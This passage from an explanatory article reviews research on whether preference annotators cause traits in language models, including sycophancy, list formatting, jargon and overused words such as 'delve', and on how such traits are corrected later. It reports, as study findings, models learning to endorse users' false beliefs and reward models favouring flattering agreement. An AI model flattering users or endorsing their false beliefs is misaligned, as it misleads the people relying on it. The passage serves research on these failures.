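| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement involves claims that deserve agreement. The last row is the most troubling, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation most strongly where validation was wrong, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred pushback. The researchers suggest that how each project collects judgements matters, since a person choosing a favourite chatbot may judge differently from one taking part in a study of values. The projects also differed in their prompts and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

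The researchers conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. That seems right about the labels, but models may still learn to flatter. Training can amplify a weak preference, and a reward model trained on examples where agreement is mostly justified may learn to reward agreement in general.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in their idealised model, training makes a language model more likely to endorse a user's false belief exactly when the average of exp(r / λ), where r is the reward, is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest rewards, so a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward.

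They also showed that when the penalty is strong enough to keep training close to the starting model, the effect of the labels depends on the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose annotators prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction.

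Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When a reward model then picked the best of several answers, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those questions and fell on the others.

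This is direct evidence that optimisation follows the bias in the reward. It doesn't establish that annotators caused the bias, because the researchers didn't examine the labels behind these reward models. They propose a test. If raters favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as in one of the workflows in Mercor's template. A project could compare that workflow with one where somebody else rates the answers.

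### Tracing a trait to annotators

To show that annotators caused a trait, researchers need the labels that trained the model, and ideally a second model trained on labels without the preference in question. Outsiders rarely have either for a commercial system. OpenAI's early summarisation project comes close to showing this kind of cause, because its annotators preferred copied sentences and the model trained on their labels copied almost everything. The MultiPref experiment also offers fairly convincing evidence about length, since the researchers knew the labels and the starting models.

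Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced biases in four reward models to a sample of their training data. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the models' preferences with those of new human judges. The models' preferences differed from the judges' on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested structure. The models' preference for lists is therefore similar to people's, while their preference for jargon seems to exaggerate a slight bias toward it in the labels.

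Overused words are the most publicised case. After ChatGPT appeared, "delve" and similar words became much more common in scientific papers, and some commentators suggested the words came from the English of annotators in Africa. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a link in two steps. First, they took two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before instruction and preference training and one from after, and had each continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words and the earlier one 0.6 times. Most of the words that other researchers had called overused were also more common in the later version's text.

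They then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators, and asked them to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with many of these words and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding careless participants, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With that error, 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The 4,039 ratings carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the preference could be due to chance.

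The result for "nuanced" also counts against the explanation. The word had the largest increase of any, yet participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have come to recognise it as an AI word. In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they found signs of a similar reaction to "delve".

Even a solid preference would leave gaps in the argument, because none of the participants is known to have labelled data for Meta and the two versions of Llama differ in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward acknowledge these limits and note that nobody has substantiated the idea about African English. Annotators may have contributed to the overuse of certain words, but the study doesn't show that they did, let alone that they shared a norm about vocabulary.

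Annotators may also share a preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators favoured responses to which a base model already assigned high probability, even when the answers were equally correct. More preference data does not remove this bias, which may help explain why models' answers become less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), citing another study, attributes that loss of variety to preference training rather than to the supervised training before it. The bias could come from ordinary human taste rather than from a norm among annotators.

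### Correcting a habit after training

Developers can remove some of these habits later. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on new examples that marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as the worse one. Disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did and the new examples pushed them further away. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that further supervised training could bring the diversity of a model's writing closer to a chosen target.

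Commercial models have also lost noticeable stylistic habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words even when told to avoid them, while the later GPT-5.4 used 0.29. The paper attributes such differences to all of each company's training after the initial stage, so they are not evidence about annotators in particular.

Correction is harder when nobody knows how much of a preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can show how annotators differ in their preference for a feature, but not how much of their shared preference is a mistake. If everyone favours long answers, the labels look the same whether length makes answers better or everyone shares a bias towards it. Someone has to decide which explanation is right, or find evidence outside the votes.

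With their own method, the developer names a feature, and training by default keeps it about as common as it was before preference training. This removed 81% to 95% of the planted bias about names and roughly half of the added length on MultiPref. Features the developer doesn't name stay in the model. Suppressing one feature can also strengthen another. When the researchers applied an existing length penalty at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, higher than without the penalty.
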